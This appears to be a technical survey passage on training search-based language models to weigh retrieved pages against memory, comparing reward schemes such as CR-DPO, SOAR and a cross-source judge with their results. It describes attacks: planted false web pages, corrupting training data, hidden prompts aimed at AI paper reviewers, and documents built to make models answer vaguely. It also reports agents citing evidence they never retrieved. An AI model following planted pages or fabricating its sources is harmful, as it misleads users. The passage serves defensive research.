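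Under provenance-weighted trust, a comment's origin is the account that posted it, so that account's record should set the comment's weight. Moderation adds some evidence, since a false claim may not last long in a well-run community. But moderation can fail badly, as when one editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that went undetected for more than a decade.

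### Honest sources without a record

Laplace's rule gives a source with no record a reliability of 1/2 and therefore a factor of 1, so the system ignores it. That is right for most anonymous new pages and wrong for a local blogger who is the first to report a chemical leak. Requiring a second origin has the same effect. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, half of the true claims came from only one origin, and a rule that waited for two accepted only half of the truths. When 80% of the true claims had one origin, it accepted 22%. It didn't even keep out the lies. With ten reprints of a false claim and a detector that catches each with probability 0.92, the chance of missing at least one is

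$$1-0.92^{10}\approx 57\%$$

and a missed reprint looks like a second origin. An attacker can raise this chance by adding more copies, which the blogger has no way to match honestly.

A system can include the blogger's claim without accepting it as true by telling the user that one new source reports a leak and that nobody has confirmed it. It can also look for primary evidence. If the blogger links to an inspection report on the regulator's website, the system can open that report and give the claim the regulator's weight, however new the blog is.

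## Rewards that teach a model when to doubt a page

A developer who can retrain a model can also change which behavior they reward. The goal is to train the model to follow accurate pages and doubt false ones, which is harder than lowering f for every page.

### The same reward for an honest page and a false one

For example, a model may correctly remember that Claude Shannon was born in 1916. In one training exercise it reads an accurate page that gives 1916, and in another it reads a false page that gives 1917. The table shows the scores two behaviours receive under a reward based only on whether the page supports the answer, and under an outcome reward whose reference answer comes from outside the pages.

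| Behaviour | Support, honest page | Support, false page | Outcome, honest page | Outcome, false page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both pages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows only the honest page | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the support reward, the model earns 1 for following a page, whether or not the page is honest, and loses a point for doubting the false one. Training on this reward therefore makes the false page's answer, 1917, more likely, while training on the outcome reward makes the correct answer, 1916, more likely. The outcome reward works only if its reference answer comes from a source the attacker can't edit.

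However, an outcome reward isn't enough by itself, because a model that ignored every page and answered from memory would also earn full marks here. The training also needs questions on which memory is wrong and the page is right. Context-DPO has the opposite problem. Its preferred answer always follows the passage, so it never rewards a model for doubting the passage.

The model also needs some clue that separates right pages from wrong ones, such as a memory of the fact, a second page or a sign of where the claim came from. Without one, if 97% of the training pages are right, its best policy is to follow them all. A penalty for wrong answers hardly changes this. Under the rule that Yang and colleagues derived for EchoSpec, answering earns more expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ), where λ is the penalty. A model without clues would therefore abstain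 only if λ were above 0.97/0.03, or about 32, far more than the 0.1 they used.

### Comparing the page with memory

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the name *situated faithfulness* to the goal of answering correctly whether the page is right or wrong. They test each question once with a true page and once with a false one, and average the two accuracies. A model can rely only on its memory when the page is false, so one that knows 60% of the answers can score at most 100% with true pages and 60% with false ones, an average of 80%.

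GPT-4o wrote many of the false pages by altering true ones, but one question set, RedditQA, uses real Reddit posts that contain mistakes. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of the RedditQA questions correctly from memory, but 12.5% after reading the post containing the mistake.

To improve on this, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B with a method called CR-DPO, which makes its own training pairs:

1. The model answers from memory, and the researchers compare its answer with the reference.
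2. If the answer is wrong, they show the model a true page and ask it to explain why the page is right. This explanation becomes the preferred text. They then tell the model, falsely, that the page is wrong, and its defence of its own answer becomes the rejected text.
3. If the answer is right, they reverse the roles, so that the defence of memory becomes the preferred text.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

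The table compares the trained model with the original model under an ordinary prompt. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of pages that would have to be false for the trained model to give more correct answers overall than the original.

| Questions | Memory alone | True page, ordinary | True page, CR-DPO | False page, ordinary | False page, CR-DPO | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
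| RedditQA | 76.7% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 9.7% | 71.6% | 4% |
| TriviaQA | 69.7% | 96.0% | 85.3% | 12.0% | 61.0% | 18% |
| PopQA | 43.0% | 98.3% | 89.3% | 14.3% | 42.7% | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 42.7% | 87.3% | 76.3% | 12.0% | 36.0% | 31% |
| ClashEval | 19.3% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 40% |
| FreshQA | 32.7% | 91.3% | 70.0% | 2.7% | 29.3% | 44% |

The paper's own score rises on all six sets because it gives true and false pages equal weight. If 3% of pages were false, accuracy would fall from 88.6% to 68.8% on FreshQA, which includes questions about recent changes, and would barely change on RedditQA. The method therefore suits well-known facts that people often get wrong, but does badly when pages are mainly used to give the model newer information.

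Most of that loss comes from asking the model to weigh the two answers rather than from the preference training. Before training, the model scored 66.0% with this procedure on FreshQA's true pages, and training raised this to 70.0%. Across all six sets, training raised the average score from 53.5% to 62.4%.

The model also learned better from its own explanations than from GPT-4o's, which led to worse results on five of the six sets. GPT-4o's explanations rely on facts that Llama doesn't know, so a developer would probably have to remake the training data for each model.

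The false pages stayed fixed, so no attacker adapted them to the trained model's responses. An attacker wouldn't need to study the model much, because CR-DPO raised accuracy with false pages by less than three percentage points on ClashEval, which covers subjects the model mostly doesn't know.

### Rewarding independent sources and honest treatment of conflict

Pages can also be checked against each other, which doesn't depend on what the model remembers. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) first audited 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had all passed a correctness check. A third cited several pages that traced back to a single origin, and another eighth overlooked a conflict between the retrieved pages.

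Their reward comes from a judge model that works down a decision tree and stops at the first failure:

| Step | What the answer must do | Reward if it fails here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cite a relevant retrieved page for its main claim | 0 |
| 2 | Cite at least two pages that support the claim | 1/6 |
| 3 | Draw on at least two independent origins | 2/6 |
| 4 | Notice any conflict between the pages | 3/6 |
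| 5 | Attribute the conflict to particular sources or, if there is none, state the claim without exaggeration | 4/6 |
| 6 | If there is a conflict, weigh the sources' authority, date and consistency | 5/6 |

An answer that passes every step it reaches earns 1.

Ordinary answers rarely got as far as step 6, so the judge would have had little to learn from them. The researchers took real questions and search results, added copied, conflicting or independent documents where needed, and rewrote the answers to fail at chosen steps, which produced 17,477 training examples. After training, the judge, a version of Qwen3-4B, found the exact point of failure 83.9% of the time, up from 38.3%.

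They then trained Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed search results, with this judge's score as the only reward. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the model's answers to 512 questions before and after training, on a scale from 1 (failing the first step) to 7 (passing everything). The average rating rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

Much of that gain came from better citing, as the number of answers without a valid citation fell from 186 to 20. Among answers with a valid citation, the share reaching step 5 or beyond rose from 30% to 42%, so the model also improved at the harder steps. But it still overlooked a conflict in 110 answers.

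This reward never checks the answer against the facts. If only one honest page covers a subject, an answer that cites it fails at step 2 and earns 1/6. If a publisher writes separate false articles for two sites and the search returns only those, an answer repeating them can earn 1. If the search also returns an honest page, the model has to report the disagreement and weigh the sources, which makes the publisher's task much harder. Zhao and colleagues say their reward should supplement a correctness check, not replace it. They didn't test the trained model against an attacker who tailors pages to pass the tree.

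### SOAR and the corrupted training test

With an outcome reward, it matters whether the model can tell which of its sources led to the right answer. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, keep them apart. Each time the agent searches, the system also gives the model the query alone, without its earlier reasoning, and has it list what it remembers. The agent then sees both lists, labelled "internal" and "external", and must declare which one its final answer came from. The reward, before a final rescaling, is

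$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{mat}}$$

where each part is 0 or 1. $R_{\text{ans}}$ pays for matching the reference answer, $R_{\text{fmt}}$ for the right layout, and $R_{\text{mat}}$ for an answer that appears in the declared source.

Given the false page about Shannon, a model that answers 1917 and declares "external" earns 0.3. It earns 1.3 if it answers 1916 and declares "internal", provided 1916 is on the list of what it remembers. The matching part gives 0.1 in both cases, so the reward separates the true answer from the false one only through the reference answer.

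SOAR is mainly meant to stop agents from making up evidence. In one example that the paper counts as fabrication, Search-R1 correctly answered that the Louisiana Purchase was signed in Paris, although no document it retrieved mentioned Paris. SOAR reduced the fabrication rate of agents based on Qwen2.5-3B from 16.1% under Search-R1's training to 4.1%, and raised average accuracy from 37.2% to 41.4%.

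The researchers also corrupted 5% of the training examples. They chose obscure questions that the model could answer from memory and replaced the correct retrieved text with misleading text. The table shows how this affected average accuracy on ordinary test questions for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training method | Clean training | 5% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SOAR | 44.8% | 42.9% |
| AutoRefine | 42.5% | 39.2% |
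| Search-R1 | 41.5% | 37.6% |
| IKEA | 40.2% | 36.4% |

According to the paper, the other methods' agents had come to distrust outside sources. They earned the reward on corrupted questions only by answering from memory, and they kept relying on memory when the retrieved text was right. Fabrication also rose slightly, from 16.1% to 18.2% for Search-R1 and from 4.1% to 4.4% for SOAR, which is consistent with this explanation.

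This suggests that mixing false pages into training to teach scepticism could backfire by making a model worse at using honest pages. An attacker might also be able to sabotage an agent that trains on the live web in the same way, by publishing enough false pages.

The final questions came with ordinary retrieved text, so the test doesn't show that SOAR's agent resists false pages. An agent that still trusted everything it retrieved might have done equally well. Huang, Tang and colleagues leave "actively malicious misinformation" to future work, so they have no results against an adaptive attacker either.

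### Steering the answer without retraining

Intent-guided decoding (IGD), which Jin and colleagues propose, leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts its word choices as it writes. For each token, the system calculates probabilities under the user's own prompt with the page ($p_{\text{user}}$), under a prompt to follow the page strictly ($p_{\text{page}}$), and without the page ($p_{\text{mem}}$, averaged over three prompts). It then combines them:

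$$p_{\text{final}} \propto p_{\text{user}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{page}}}{p_{\text{mem}}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

This λ is unrelated to EchoSpec's penalty. A positive value moves the answer towards the page, and a negative value moves it towards memory. The size of λ depends on how much the page and memory disagree. Its sign depends on the confidence of each and on what the user asked for.

In a simple example, each year is one token, and the user's prompt gives 1917 a probability of 60% and 1916 a probability of 40%. If the strict prompt gives them 95% and 5%, the memory prompts give them 20% and 80%, and λ is −0.5, the probability of 1916 rises to about 85%. Before this adjustment, a filter identifies cases where the model's answer from memory is stable and strongly favored, and uses that answer directly.

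Jin and colleagues tested five models with a prompt that already warned them the text might be misleading. IGD raised accuracy by 13 to 65 percentage points on three sets of questions with misleading passages, and lowered it by 0.6 to 7.2 points on three sets with correct passages. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average changes imply that IGD's gains and losses cancel out when roughly 10% of pages are misleading.

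If the user instead asks for an answer strictly from the text, IGD encourages models to rely on that text, and they followed false passages at least as often as before. This is the right behaviour when, for example, a user asks what a contract says.

The method needs access to token probabilities and several calculations for every token. It is also limited by what the model remembers, as is a prompt that tells a model to correct false pages. The tests used fixed question sets, without an attacker who could reword a passage in response to IGD.

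### What scepticism costs

A genuine correction and a planted page both contradict the model's memory, so training a model to resist planted pages can also make it reject genuine corrections. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found this effect when models argued with a conversation partner. Models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting good corrections, those trained only to accept it became easier to mislead, and only training on both improved both. The proportion of false pages in training also matters, because a model that meets them in half of its exercises may greatly overestimate how common they are on the web for most subjects.

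Someone also has to decide what counts as correct or reliable. For RedditQA, human checkers accepted an answer if sources such as government websites, Wikipedia or textbooks supported it. Zhao and colleagues' search results carry authority levels, which the researchers describe as practical rather than universal. When human experts reviewed 1,718 of the constructed test answers, they disagreed with the judge models' verdicts on 332, or 19%.

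The developer's choice of reference is a minor concern when the question is about a birth year, but a more serious one when the question is whether a supplement works or who started a war. The model learns to follow that choice, and users have no list of trusted sources to inspect or challenge.

A model trained on made-up false pages can also learn to recognize them by superficial features. In an early version of Zhao and colleagues' data, a simple rule based on date format, length and missing web-page clutter caught 90.5% of the added documents with no false alarms. A model could have learned to distrust short, tidy pages instead of weighing the evidence. The researchers removed these signs by matching each added document to the pages around it, but an attacker's pages will have other features that no training set anticipated.

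Describing an attacker's earlier strategies in a model's prompt helps only to a degree. In experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, GLM-5.1 recovered well on one question set when given these descriptions. On another set, the share of questions it answered correctly without using the forgery rose from 9% in the first round to 48% in the third, compared with 74% without an attack.

Some developers train the attacker along with the model. *SafeReview* (2026), which protects AI reviewers of scientific papers from hidden prompts, reports that a defender trained on a single fixed set of attacks can still be beaten by attacks aimed at its weak points, so it retrains the attacker against each new defender. *CoER* (2026) also brings back earlier attackers so that the defender doesn't forget how to handle them. Both deal with hidden instructions, while *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes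 a method for false documents called ATM. In ATM, one model writes documents meant to prevent correct answers, another learns to answer correctly anyway, and the two take turns training.

Attackers can also exploit a model's learned doubt. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes documents written to rank well and then make the model give a vague, non-committal answer. Such a document doesn't have to convince the model of anything, so a reward that only penalizes false answers would not counter this attack. EchoSpec's reward counters it slightly because it gives no credit for an abstention when the evidence could have settled the question.
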